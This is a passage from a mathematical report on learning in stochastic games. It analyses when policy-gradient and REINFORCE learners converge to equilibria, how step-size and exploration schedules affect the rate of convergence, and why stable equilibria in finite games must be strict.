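- γ_n⟨v(π_n), π_n − π⋆⟩ is the pull of the true gradient. It is negative near a stable equilibrium.
- γ_n⟨U_n, π_n − π⋆⟩ is the effect of the noise. It can have either sign and averages to zero.
- γ_n·diam·B_n is the most that the bias can add, if it points directly away from π⋆.
- ½γ_n²‖v̂_n‖² is the cost of taking a step of finite length, which can overshoot. It is never negative.

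The pull of the gradient has to outweigh the other three over an infinite run. The bias adds at most diam times the sum of γ_n B_n, which behaves like the sum of 1/n^(p+ℓ_b) and is finite exactly when p + ℓ_b > 1. If the sum were infinite, the bound would not limit how far a persistent bias could carry the players, however small the steps.

The noise errors from different episodes are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The accumulated noise has variance at most diam² times the sum of γ_n²σ_n², which behaves like the sum of 1/n^(2p−2ℓ_σ) and is finite when p − ℓ_σ exceeds 1/2. Under the same condition, the sum of the overshoot terms has a finite expected value, because the expected value of ‖v̂_n‖² is at most 3(G² + B_n² + σ_n²), where G is the largest norm of the gradient.

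A finite total can still be large enough to push the players out of the region where the gradients point back. Suppose this region contains all profiles within distance ϱ of π⋆, and let the players start with energy at most a. Write M_n for the accumulated noise, S_n for the accumulated bias and overshoot, and W_n for M_n² + S_n. As long as W_n has never exceeded a, M_n is at most √a and S_n is at most a, so the energy is at most 2a + √a. If a is small enough that 2a + √a < ϱ²/2, the players are still inside the region, the gradient still pulls them inwards, and the same reasoning covers the next episode. (Giannou and colleagues write the requirement as 2a + √a < ϱ, but the energy is half the squared distance, so the right-hand side has to be ϱ²/2.)

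The players can therefore escape only if W_n exceeds a at some point. To bound the chance of this, the proof counts errors only up to the first time W_n crosses a. Zero-mean noise drops out of the average growth of W_n, leaving

C = Σ [diam·γ_n B_n + γ_n²(diam²·σ_n² + (3/2)(G² + B_n² + σ_n²))].

A nonnegative quantity with an average of at most C exceeds a threshold a with probability at most C/a. The theorem's two conditions make C finite, and C goes to zero as γ shrinks or m grows, so the players can make C/a smaller than any positive δ.

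The remaining step is to show that players who never leave the region converge to π⋆. Suppose they stayed some minimum distance away from π⋆ forever. The gradient would then lower the energy by at least c·γ_n in every episode, for some positive c. Since the steps have an infinite sum and the error terms do not grow as fast, the energy would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the policies come arbitrarily close to π⋆ again and again. The energy also converges to a limit, because its average increase in each episode is at most a term whose sum over all episodes is finite. That limit must be zero, since the energy comes arbitrarily close to zero.

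Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games*, prove a version with the same two conditions for a much larger family of methods. They allow any energy function that decreases along the true gradients in place of the squared distance, and the target can be a set of profiles instead of a single one. They bound each of the three error sums by a quarter of the energy needed to escape, and the energy at the starting position by the last quarter. Their framework covers, for example, the extra-gradient method, in which players take a trial step and then update with the gradient they find there. The trial step acts as a bias proportional to the step size, so ℓ_b equals p, and the bias condition again becomes p > 1/2.

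### Which schedules satisfy the conditions

Exact gradients have no bias or noise, and unbiased gradients with bounded noise have ℓ_σ = 0. In both cases the theorem applies for 1/2 < p ≤ 1. The upper limit is needed because the steps must have an infinite sum. With p = 2, for instance, the steps add up to less than 1.65γ, which may be too little for the players to reach the equilibrium.

REINFORCE needs exploration, say ε_n = ε/(n+m)^r. The bias is of order ε_n, so ℓ_b = r. The noise has a standard deviation of order 1/√ε_n, so ℓ_σ = r/2. The conditions then become

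r > 1 − p and r < 2p − 1.

The exploration rate must decrease fast enough for the total bias to be finite, but slowly enough to limit the noise. A suitable r exists only if 1 − p < 2p − 1, which means p > 2/3.

| Step exponent p | Exact or unbiased gradients | REINFORCE: allowed r | Allowed r with a looser noise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covered | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Covered | Between 0.1 and 0.8 | Between 0.1 and 0.4 |
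| 0.7 | Covered | Between 0.3 and 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | Covered | None | None |

The windows exclude their endpoints. The last column follows from Mertikopoulos and colleagues, who bound the noise of reward-only estimates by 1/ε_n instead of 1/√ε_n. Their condition is 1 − p < r < p − 1/2, which requires p > 3/4. A narrower window in a paper can result from a cruder estimate of the variance, since the learners may be doing the same thing in both columns.

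*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou and colleagues) gives the same window as the third column for the single-state case. It mentions a popular choice, p just above 2/3 and r just above 1/3, at the corner of the window where the steps shrink most slowly.

Neither baselines nor averaging a fixed number of episodes per update widens the window, because both reduce the variance only by a constant factor. If the players instead average a growing number of episodes, proportional to n^k before update n, then ℓ_σ falls by k/2 and the upper limit on r rises to 2p − 1 + k. However, later updates then require many more episodes.

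A similar tension appears in games with continuous states and controls, where players explore by adding random noise to their controls. According to *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), the rate at which this noise fades limits convergence through both the players' estimation errors and the noise itself. The players learn without observing one another, so each has to generate informative data through its own exploration.

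### Constant exploration

If the exploration rate stays at a fixed ε, then ℓ_b is zero, so p + ℓ_b cannot exceed 1 for any allowed p. The sum of γ_n B_n is then infinite, and the theorem does not apply.

With a constant exploration rate ε, the players are in effect learning a different game, in which a fixed share of every player's moves is random. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) analyses constant exploration in this way. An equilibrium of the perturbed game is only an approximate equilibrium of the original, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

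In the two-state game, exploration lowers the players' reward and, at high enough rates, also changes what they learn. If both players have always-C as their policy and explore at rate 0.1, they play C with probability 0.95 in each state. The gradients still favour C in both states, so always-C remains a resting point of the learning process. But each player earns about 2.80 per episode instead of 3.15. If only one player stopped exploring, that player would gain about 0.06.

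At higher rates, always-C stops being a resting point. When both players play C with the same probability x in every state, the difference in value between C and D in state G is

−0.2 − 0.02x + 0.56x² − 0.08x³.

This equals 0.26 at x = 1 and turns negative once x falls below about 0.65. Players whose policy is always-C and who explore at rate ε play C with probability 1 − ε/2, which falls to 0.65 when ε is about 0.7. At higher exploration rates, their gradients in G favour D even though their policies are exactly the cooperative equilibrium.

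Always-C thus tolerates a lot of exploration, whereas even a small lasting bias shifts a mixed equilibrium. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) separates this shift from random fluctuation for a class of learning dynamics in zero-sum games. Fluctuations keep the players near the resting point rather than exactly at it, while bias shifts the point itself. Both effects disappear only if the errors shrink to zero.

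Some methods leave the bias in place because this makes the noise easier to control. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) keeps every action's probability above a fixed floor. This bounds the noise and allows any step-size exponent above 1/2 and up to 1, but the players reach only an approximate Nash policy.

### Why the guarantee is local

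A game can have several stable equilibria, so where the players end up depends on where they start. The two-state game, for example, has three strict equilibria. In other games, the gradients can lead the players into cycles that contain no equilibrium.

The boundary between cooperation and defection is less obvious than the point at x ≈ 0.65 suggests. Suppose the players have exact gradients, take small steps and start with the same probability of C in both states.

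- From 0.5, the gradient favours D in G and C in B. The probability of C in B climbs to a little below 0.8 while cooperation in G collapses. Returning to G is then worth too little to justify cooperating in B, and the players end at always-D.
- From 0.7, all the gradients initially favour C, yet the players still end at always-D.
- From 0.75, the players reach always-C.

The start at 0.7 fails because cooperation rises much faster in B than in G. As the players cooperate more in B, the game returns to G sooner after a defection, so defecting in G lowers their later payoffs by less. Once they always cooperate in B, the gradient in G favours C only if their probability of cooperating in G is above about 0.77, and it is still below that.

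This also limits the region in which the proof works. A profile with probability 1 of C in B and just under 0.77 in G violates the stability inequality and lies at distance 0.47 from always-C. So ϱ can be at most 0.47, and the requirement 2a + √a < ϱ²/2 limits the starting energy a to about 0.0086. If all four probabilities of C are equal at the start, each must be at least about 0.95 for the theorem to apply. Exact gradient play reaches always-C when all four start at 0.75, so the theorem's neighbourhood is much smaller than the set of starting points that lead to always-C.

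### Why convergence is not certain

Even players who start very close to an equilibrium can move away from it through bad luck. Suppose both players have the policy always-C, explore at rate 0.1 and use a step size of 0.1. An episode starts in G, player 1 happens to defect while exploring, player 2 cooperates, and the game stops. Player 1 has earned 1 with an action that it takes with probability 0.05, so REINFORCE gives an estimate of 20 for D in G and 0 for C. The update lowers player 1's probability of C in G by half of 0.1 × 20, which is 1, so its policy in G changes from always cooperating to always defecting.

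This episode has a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 1 in 210. Afterwards, player 2's gradient in G favours D, since cooperating against a defector earns nothing and does not keep the game in G. Player 1's gradient still favours C as long as player 2 cooperates, so the players may recover, but are not guaranteed to.

With a step size of 0.001, the same episode would move player 1's probability of C by only 0.01, and later updates would have time to reverse the change before another such episode. Unlucky episodes are just as frequent with smaller steps, but it takes many of them close together to drive the players away. The probability of that is small but rarely zero, which is why the theorem includes the 1 − δ.

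If an energy function decreases along the gradients everywhere, not just near the equilibrium, the players can recover however far noise pushes them away. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that they then converge with probability 1 from every starting point. Few stochastic games have such a function.

### How γ and m control the risk

For unbiased gradients with bounded noise, the bound C/a on the probability of failure is proportional to γ², so halving γ reduces the bound by a factor of four. In their general framework, Mertikopoulos and colleagues state this as a rule that γ should be proportional to the square root of the acceptable failure probability.

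The effect of m depends on p. With p = 1, the sum of 1/(n+m)² is about 1/m, so doubling m halves the bound. With p = 0.7, the sum is about 2.5/m^0.4, so m must be 5.7 times as large to halve the bound.

For REINFORCE, the bias contributes a sum proportional to γε and the noise a sum proportional to γ²/ε. A smaller γ reduces both, while a smaller ε reduces the bias but raises the noise. With p = 1 and r = 0.5, both sums shrink like 1/√m, so halving the bound requires quadrupling m. Near the edge of the allowed window, for example at p = 0.7 and r = 0.35, both sums shrink like 1/m^0.05, so halving the bound requires increasing m by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Such a schedule satisfies the theorem, but in practice only tuning γ and ε can make it reliable.

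The bound is a poor guide to actual values. For always-C with p = 1, γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 1, it requires m to be over three million, even with the largest possible ϱ. Most of this comes from G, because the gradient at always-C has a length of about 30. Nearly all of that length comes from a component common to C and D, which the projection removes. Without it, an m of tens of thousands would be enough. Both numbers are worst-case requirements and give little indication of how often a run would fail with a smaller m.

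### Why the conditions are not necessary

A schedule that violates the conditions may still converge. The proof assumes that the bias always points away from the equilibrium, but sometimes it points towards it. At always-C, for instance, exploration at rate 0.1 strengthens the pull towards C in state B. The proof also allows for overshooting in every episode, even with exact gradients. Giannou and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, a small constant step size (p = 0) is enough near a second-order stationary equilibrium.

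With noisy gradients, constant steps can work near a strict equilibrium if the players change how they project. In lazy projection, each player keeps a running total of its raw gradient steps and projects only the total onto the set of policies:

y_{n+1} = y_n + γ_n v̂_n, π_{n+1} = proj(y_{n+1}).

At always-D in the two-state game, the gradient gap in G is 0.10 in favour of D. With a constant step size γ, the total for D gains about 0.10γn on the total for C over n episodes. If the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 5, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 5γ√n. The gain equals this standard deviation after 2,500 episodes and is ten times as large after 250,000. Once the total for D is ahead by at least 1, the projected policy plays D with certainty. The players still need a large enough initial lead for D and a small γ, because early noise could otherwise move them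 away from always-D.

This argument avoids the squared-step term because it tracks a difference between totals, which changes linearly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the general result for what they call coherent sets, which include strict equilibria. Constant steps suffice for these sets if the bias shrinks at some rate and the noise has slightly thinner tails than finite variance guarantees. For reward-only learning in one-step games, they allow any step exponent from 0 to 1 with any exploration exponent between 0 and 1/2. Exploration still has to fade, but its exponent no longer depends on p.

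Ordinary projected gradient ascent lacks this property. It discards whatever part of each step falls outside the set of policies, so a player at always-D never builds up a lead. With a step size of 0.1 and the same noise, nearly half of the updates would move the player's probability of C in G away from zero. More generally, *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that noisy learners with constant steps stay spread around an equilibrium instead of settling on it, and that smaller steps and weaker noise tighten the spread.

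## How fast learning converges under each kind of feedback

With suitable schedules, players who start near a stable equilibrium will probably converge to it, but stability alone does not guarantee how fast. If the equilibrium is second-order stationary, the gradients' pull toward it shrinks no faster than in proportion to the players' distance from it. Giannou and colleagues use this property to derive a convergence rate for each kind of feedback.

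### A recursion for the expected distance

The derivation starts from the energy inequality of the previous section, where D_n is half the squared distance to the equilibrium π⋆. The quadratic bound makes the pull of the true gradient at least 2μγ_n·D_n in the inward direction. Averaging over the noise removes the noise term, which leaves

E[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 − 2μγ_n)·E[D_n] + diam·γ_n·B_n + ½γ_n²·E‖v̂_n‖².

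Each episode reduces the expected energy by a fraction 2μγ_n and adds at most the last two terms, which come from bias and overshooting.

The inequality applies only while the players are in the region where the quadratic bound holds, so Giannou and colleagues set a run's energy to zero once the run leaves that region. The noise still averages to zero, because the noise in episode n cannot affect whether the run left earlier. The resulting rates are averages over the runs that never leave, and conditioning on staying in the region multiplies the bound by at most 1/(1 − δ).

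Now insert the schedules. With steps of order 1/n^p, the bias term shrinks like 1/n^(p+ℓ_b) and the overshoot term like 1/n^(2p−2ℓ_σ). The slower of the two dominates, so the total gain is at most C/n^(p+q) for some constant C, with

q = min(ℓ_b, p − 2ℓ_σ).

Loss and gain balance when (2μγ/n^p)·D = C/n^(p+q), or D = C/(2μγ·n^q). If the energy can decrease as fast as this balance value, the squared distance shrinks like 1/n^q.

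### Chung's lemma and the trap at p = 1

A lemma Kai Lai Chung proved in 1954 gives conditions under which the energy shrinks at a known rate. If a quantity loses a fraction c/n^p of itself in round n and gains at most d/n^(p+q), it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^q, up to a constant factor, when p is below 1, or when p equals 1 and c is greater than q.

The extra condition at p = 1 concerns how fast the effect of the starting value fades. *A Generalized Version of Chung's Lemma and its Applications* (Jiang, Li et al., 2024) gives a version with explicit constants. Apart from an offset in n, its bound for p = 1 is d/((c − q)·n^q) plus a term from the starting value that shrinks like 1/n^c. If c is smaller than q, that term shrinks more slowly than the errors and determines the rate. If c is only slightly larger than q, the bound still shrinks like 1/n^q, but the constant d/(c − q) is very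 large.

In the game, c = 2μγ. If p = 1 and 2μγ < q, the squared distance shrinks only like 1/n^(2μγ). For example, μ = 0.1 and γ = 1 give a rate of 1/n^0.2, so reducing the squared distance tenfold takes 100,000 times as many episodes. When 2μγ = q, the recursion adds a factor of log n, which the theorem of Giannou and colleagues leaves out.

Step sizes that shrink more slowly avoid this problem. The table shows the fraction of the initial squared distance that remains after 10,000 episodes with 2μγ = 0.2, m = 0 and no errors.

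| Step exponent p | Share of the starting squared distance left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 per cent |
| 0.9 | 4 per cent |
| 0.7 | 0.004 per cent |

Lowering p also lowers q. With unbiased gradients, q = p, so p = 0.9 guarantees a rate of 1/n^0.9, rather than 1/n, for any value of γ.

Reducing γ lowers the risk that noise drives the players away, but at p = 1 it can make convergence extremely slow. Increasing m lowers the same risk without changing 2μγ, so the rate theorem requires a large m rather than a small γ.

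Players rarely know μ, which depends on the equilibrium they approach. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same difficulty for single learners. With steps proportional to 1/n, too small a constant makes the rate "arbitrarily slow", so choosing the constant requires a good estimate of the pull toward the solution. Bach and Moulines, in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning*, recommend shrinking the steps more slowly and averaging the iterates, which recovers the optimal rate without careful tuning. A good average is less useful in a game, since the players' rewards depend on their current policies.

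Giannou and colleagues suggest a heuristic for a fixed budget of episodes, which is to use a constant step size for much of the budget and then switch to steps of order 1/n. The constant steps move the policies toward equilibrium quickly, and the shrinking steps then reduce the effect of noise.

### Exact gradients

Even without bias or noise, the recursion contains the overshoot term, so with shrinking steps it gives only a 1/n rate. This rate is far too pessimistic because the gradient need not be zero at an equilibrium on the boundary of the policy set. The overshoot term includes the gradient's full length, even though the projection cancels the part that points out of the set.

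Giannou and colleagues sharpen the inequality by subtracting the gradient at the equilibrium. Stationarity allows this, since ⟨v(π⋆), π − π⋆⟩ is never positive. With a constant step size γ they obtain

D_{n+1} ≤ D_n + γ⟨v(π_n) − v(π⋆), π_n − π⋆⟩ + ½γ²‖v(π_n) − v(π⋆)‖².

Every term on the right now vanishes at the equilibrium. Let Λ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. The last term is then at most γ²Λ²D_n, and if the middle term is at most −2μγD_n, then

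D_{n+1} ≤ (1 − 2μγ + γ²Λ²)·D_n.

The factor is below 1 whenever γ < 2μ/Λ², so the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per episode. The best step size is μ/Λ², which gives a factor of 1 − μ²/Λ². If μ/Λ is 0.1, each episode removes 1 per cent of the squared distance. Reducing it from 1 to 10⁻⁴ takes about 920 episodes, and reaching 10⁻⁸ takes another 920.

The quadratic bound alone does not imply the bound on the middle term, because subtracting v(π⋆) removes a contribution that is negative or zero, which can increase the inner product. The stronger Jacobian condition does imply the bound near the equilibrium, but always-C in the two-state game violates that condition, so the proof fails there. Exact gradients still converge there, since Zhang, Ren and Li show by a different argument that they reach strict equilibria in finitely many steps.

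### Unbiased gradients and rewards alone

When the gradients are unbiased and their noise is bounded, there is no bias term and ℓ_σ = 0, so q = p. The best guaranteed rate is then 1/n, at p = 1 with 2μγ > 1.

For REINFORCE with an exploration rate of order 1/n^r, ℓ_b = r and ℓ_σ = r/2, so q = min(r, p − r), which is largest at r = p/2. With p = 1 and r = 1/2, the squared distance shrinks like 1/√n if 2μγ > 1/2.

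Setting all constants to one shows how much the difference matters. A squared distance of 10⁻⁴ is a distance of 0.01, which puts each action's probability off by about 0.7 percentage points if the whole error lies in one two-action choice.

| Feedback | Guaranteed rate | Episodes to reach 10⁻⁴ | Episodes to reach 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased gradients | 1/n | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| REINFORCE, r = 1/2 | 1/√n | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

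A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes per second would need ten seconds to reach the first target with unbiased gradients and 28 hours with REINFORCE. Getting ten times closer takes 100 times as many episodes if the squared distance shrinks at the rate 1/n, and 10,000 times as many if it shrinks at 1/√n.

In practice, the constants are seldom close to one. With unbiased gradients and p = 1, the recursion gives a squared distance of about γ²V/((2μγ − 1)·n), where V bounds the average squared length of an estimate. This is smallest at γ = 1/μ, where it equals V/(μ²n). If V = 25 and μ = 0.1, the squared distance is about 2,500/n, so reaching the target of 10⁻⁴ takes about 25 million episodes, compared with 10,000 if the constant were one.

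### Whether 1/n is the limit

Giannou and colleagues state that the 1/n rate for unbiased noisy gradients cannot be improved, even if the quadratic bound holds everywhere. They support this with standard lower bounds from convex optimisation for maximising strongly concave functions with noisy gradients.

A one-dimensional example shows where such bounds come from. Suppose a learner wants to maximise −½(x − θ)² without knowing θ. The gradient at x is θ − x, so adding x to a noisy gradient gives a noisy measurement of θ. The average of n measurements with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/n. No method, whatever its step sizes, has a better worst case, because the limit comes from the amount of information in the data.

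It is less clear whether the limit applies to stochastic games. A function like this cannot occur in a one-step game, where a player's value is linear in its own probabilities. Giannou and colleagues do not construct a stochastic game in which 1/n is the best possible rate, and equilibria that are second-order stationary but not strict may be rare. At strict equilibria, learners with lazy projection can converge faster than 1/n, because they reach the equilibrium after finitely many episodes. The lower bound therefore limits the rate that the quadratic bound alone can guarantee, but it may not describe convergence at the equilibria players usually reach.

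### A tighter treatment of the bias

For REINFORCE, the proof bounds the effect of the bias loosely. This effect is at most γ_n·B_n times the current distance to the equilibrium, but Giannou and colleagues replace that distance with the diameter of the policy set, which is much larger when players are already close to the equilibrium.

The recursion can give a loose bound on the error caused by bias. Suppose the two-state game has μ = 1 and a constant bias of length B = 0.01. The policy set has diameter 2√2, so with vanishing steps and no noise, the recursion only guarantees that the squared distance settles at or below diam·B/μ, about 0.028. But the pull of the gradient is at least μ times the distance, so it outweighs the bias whenever the distance exceeds B/μ = 0.01, a squared distance of 10⁻⁴.

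Keeping the actual distance in the proof takes one more step. By Young's inequality,

B_n·‖π_n − π⋆‖ ≤ (μ/2)·‖π_n − π⋆‖² + B_n²/(2μ).

The first term on the right uses up half of the gradient's pull. What remains is

E[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 − μγ_n)·E[D_n] + γ_n·B_n²/(2μ) + ½γ_n²·E‖v̂_n‖².

The bias now enters squared, so the exponent becomes min(2ℓ_b, p − 2ℓ_σ). For REINFORCE with p = 1, this is min(2r, 1 − r), which is largest at r = 1/3.

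| Exploration exponent r | Rate with the diameter | Rate with the actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 2/3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) |

The n^(−2/3) rate is calculated here from the recursion of Giannou and colleagues and is not a published theorem on stochastic games. At this rate, reaching a squared distance of 10⁻⁴ takes 10⁶ episodes instead of 10⁸, again with constants set to one. The conditions for staying near the equilibrium still hold, since r = 1/3 lies inside the allowed range at p = 1. However, with this split of the pull, γ now has to exceed 2/(3μ). An uneven split in Young's inequality lowers this threshold towards 1/(3μ).

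The two analyses agree at r = 1/2, because noise limits the rate there. The looser proof gives a weaker guarantee, and anyone who uses it to set the schedule will choose r = 1/2 and explore too little for the fastest rate.

Faster convergence comes with more exploration during learning. If ε_n is exactly 1/n^r, players still explore 1% of the time after a million episodes with r = 1/3, compared with 0.1% with r = 1/2. The squared distance between π_n and the policies they execute is of order n^(−2r), or n^(−2/3) at r = 1/3, so the executed policies converge at the same rate as π_n.

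### Rewards alone in strongly monotone games

Work on games with continuous actions, such as prices or quantities, supports the idea that the bias should enter squared. The best-studied class is that of strongly monotone games, in which

⟨v(x) − v(x′), x − x′⟩ ≤ −μ‖x − x′‖²

for every pair of action profiles x and x′. Such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the gradients pull towards it from everywhere. Second-order stationarity compares profiles only with the equilibrium, and only nearby. A standard example is a market in which several firms choose how much to produce and the price falls by b for each additional unit. The inequality then holds with μ = b.

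Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, studied players in these games who see only their own rewards. Each player shifts its action by a distance δ in a random direction, observes the reward, and multiplies that direction by d/δ times the reward, where d is the number of dimensions of its action. On average, this gives the gradient of a slightly smoothed game. A player cannot estimate its gradient by trying two actions and comparing the rewards, because the other players move in the meantime and their moves also affect the rewards.

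The bias of this estimate is of order δ and its variance is of order 1/δ². Bravo and colleagues shrink δ like n^(−1/3) and take steps of γ/n. They prove that the expected squared distance then falls like n^(−1/3). In the notation above, they require 2μγ > 1/3, which is Chung's threshold. With unbiased gradients, they obtain a rate of 1/n. For a single learner, the best possible rate from rewards alone is n^(−1/2), and Bravo and colleagues left open whether players in a game could match it.

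*Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff, 2021) showed that the same algorithm does match it. The proof treats the players' gradient estimates as unbiased estimates for the smoothed game. The equilibrium of that game lies within a distance of order δ of the original one, so smoothing adds only a term of order δ² to the players' squared distance from the original equilibrium. The proof requires the second derivatives of the payoffs to vary smoothly, which Bravo and colleagues did not assume. It also fixes δ in advance according to the target accuracy, so the players stop getting closer to the equilibrium once they reach the target.

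The two exponent formulas reproduce this history. For the shifted-action estimate with δ of order 1/n^s, both ℓ_b and ℓ_σ equal s.

| Estimate | Noise variance | Best rate with the diameter | Best rate with squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted action, δ = 1/n^s | n^(2s) | n^(−1/3), at s = 1/3 | n^(−1/2), at s = 1/4 |
| REINFORCE, ε = 1/n^r | n^r | n^(−1/2), at r = 1/2 | n^(−2/3), at r = 1/3 |

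The top row contains the rates of Bravo and colleagues and of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues. In the bottom row, only the n^(−1/2) rate of Giannou and colleagues is published.

In *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reached the rate n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with a different algorithm that adapts the shape of the random shifts to the boundary of the action set. The algorithm also gives each player the best possible guarantee against arbitrary opponents. The rate cannot be improved in general, because Ohad Shamir's 2013 lower bound already applies to one-player games.

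REINFORCE's exponent of 2/3 is consistent with that bound. Shamir's result concerns smooth, strongly concave functions of continuous actions, where a learner that shifts its action by δ divides by δ in every round. REINFORCE divides by a small probability only when the rare action occurs. An estimate of size 1/ε that occurs with probability ε has a mean square of 1/ε, whereas dividing by δ in every round gives 1/δ².

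The n^(−1/2) rate also holds without full strong monotonicity. *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium* (2023) proves it under a condition that, like second-order stationarity, compares each profile only with the equilibrium, but that must hold over the whole action set.

These rates hold on average over runs. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives the first high-probability guarantee for a single run in strongly monotone games, at the slower rate of n^(−1/4).

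## Which equilibria attract the learners

The convergence rates in the previous section depend on the quadratic bound that defines second-order stationary equilibria. Every strict equilibrium satisfies this bound, and Giannou and colleagues left open whether any other equilibrium does. For games with finitely many states and actions, a short argument shows that every second-order stationary equilibrium is strict, and that even stability, a weaker condition, implies strictness.

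### Why a stable equilibrium has to be strict

This report's derivation uses only the definition of stability and the exact identity behind gradient dominance. Suppose play reaches every state with positive probability.

1. Let player i alone move from π⋆_i towards some other policy, and let t be the fraction of the way it has gone. The product ⟨v(π), π − π⋆⟩ then contains only player i's gradient, and it equals t times the rate at which V_i changes with t. Stability makes this negative for every small t above zero, so the player's value falls strictly along every deviation.
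2. Now suppose that π⋆ is a Nash policy but not a strict one. Then in some state s, some player has an action b that it does not already choose with certainty and whose advantage is zero. If the player mixes in s, any action in the mix will do for b, because all of them have zero advantage. If the player does not mix anywhere, b is an unused action that ties with the chosen one.
3. Let the player shift probability towards b in state s and change nothing else. By the identity, its gain is a weighted sum of the average advantage, in each state, of the actions it now picks. Every one of these averages is zero, so the gain is zero for every t.
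4. The player's value is therefore constant along a deviation where step 1 requires it to fall, so π⋆ is not stable.

Strict equilibria are stable by the linear bound, so stable, second-order stationary and strict equilibria are the same profiles. The assumption about visits is not very restrictive here, because if play never reaches some state, a player can change its choice there without affecting its value, and the equilibrium is not stable.

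The two-state game has a mixed equilibrium with such a flat direction. Both players always cooperate in B, and in G each cooperates with probability about 0.766. Against this opponent, a player's value is about 2.26 in G and 1.81 in B. Defecting in B would be worth only 1.54, but in G cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same, so the player earns about 2.03 per episode however often it cooperates in G.

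Suppose chance lowers player 1's probability of C in G to 0.745. Player 1's gradient does not correct this, because at first player 1's value does not depend on that probability. Player 2's gradient in G now favours D, since cooperating is better for player 2 only if player 1 cooperates often enough. As player 2 cooperates less, player 1's gradient also favours D, and both players move towards defection in G. A small increase in player 1's probability of C instead leads both players to always-C. The mixed equilibrium lies on the boundary between starting points that lead to cooperation and starting points that don't.

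### What this means for the local theorems

Giannou and colleagues state one theorem for stable equilibria, one for second-order stationary equilibria and one for deterministic equilibria, each with a stronger conclusion than the last. Except in games with exact ties, all three apply to the same profiles. The theorem for stable equilibria never applies to a mixed equilibrium, and none of the three applies in a game whose only equilibria are mixed, such as rock-paper-scissors.

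The 1/n lower bound for unbiased noisy gradients does not bind in finite stochastic games, because every equilibrium there that satisfies the quadratic bound also satisfies the linear one.

The argument depends on actions being finite, so that a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. Firms that choose quantities on a continuous scale can have equilibria at which the payoff curves downwards in every direction, and such equilibria satisfy the quadratic bound without being strict. The argument also requires that each player can change its probabilities in one state without changing those in other states. A neural network that shares parameters across states may not be able to make the deviation in step 3.

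Stability, as defined here, requires the gradients to point inwards at every nearby profile. That is enough for attraction, but players might also spiral into an equilibrium while sometimes moving away from it. The same identity nearly rules this out for mixed equilibria. Close to a rest point, exact gradient learning with very small steps is approximately linear, and each small displacement is a combination of components that grow, shrink or rotate. Their growth rates add up to the trace of the Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries, taken over the directions that keep each state's probabilities summing to one. Each diagonal entry is the second derivative of one player's value as that player changes its policy in a single state. At a fully mixed equilibrium the value is constant along every such change, so every diagonal entry is zero. The growth rates therefore sum to zero, which means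 that if some displacements shrink, others must grow.

Otherwise, no displacement grows or shrinks to first order, which is what produces cycling in zero-sum games. If an equilibrium mixes only some of the actions and the unused ones are strictly worse, the probabilities of the unused actions fall to zero and the same sum applies to the rest. In the two-state game, the two growth rates in G are equal and opposite, so the players drift away from the equilibrium if they both move up or both move down, and return to it if they move in opposite directions.

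### Noise in one-shot games

With noisy gradients, the sharpest results are for one-shot games, which have one state and one step. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou and colleagues study the follow-the-regularised-leader family of methods. Each player keeps a running total of each action's estimated payoffs and plays the mixture of actions that maximises the average total minus a penalty. A quadratic penalty gives lazy projection, and an entropy penalty gives exponential weights, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total.

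The noise model has three conditions. The first two are close to those of the local convergence theorem. They require that the bias tends to zero and that the sums of γ_n B_n and of the mean squared steps are finite. The third is new and applies only to mixed equilibria. It requires at least one player to have two actions in its mix whose estimated payoffs differ, with positive probability, by more than some fixed amount. In almost all games, this condition holds both for players who learn what every action would have earned and for players who see only their own reward.

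Giannou and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. Stability here means that players who start close enough to the equilibrium stay close and converge to it, with a probability as near to 1 as desired. The same equilibria are stable under both kinds of feedback, although the researchers had reason to expect that scarcer information would make some less stable, since a single learner's regret depends heavily on what it observes.

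The proof that mixed equilibria do not attract the learners supposes that players stay within a tiny distance of one. Then no update can move any probability by more than twice that distance. But an update changes the gap between the probabilities of two actions in the mix by the step size times the difference in their estimated payoffs (exactly so for lazy projection). By the third condition this difference is sometimes large, so if the distance is small enough compared with the step size, one update can exceed this limit.

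In the two-state game, players at the mixed equilibrium would leave a small neighbourhood of it in the same way. In about one episode in 56, play starts in G, player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates and the game stops. REINFORCE then gives player 1 a gradient estimate of 1/0.234, or 4.27, for D and zero for C. With a step size of 0.01, player 1's probability of C falls from 0.766 to about 0.745.

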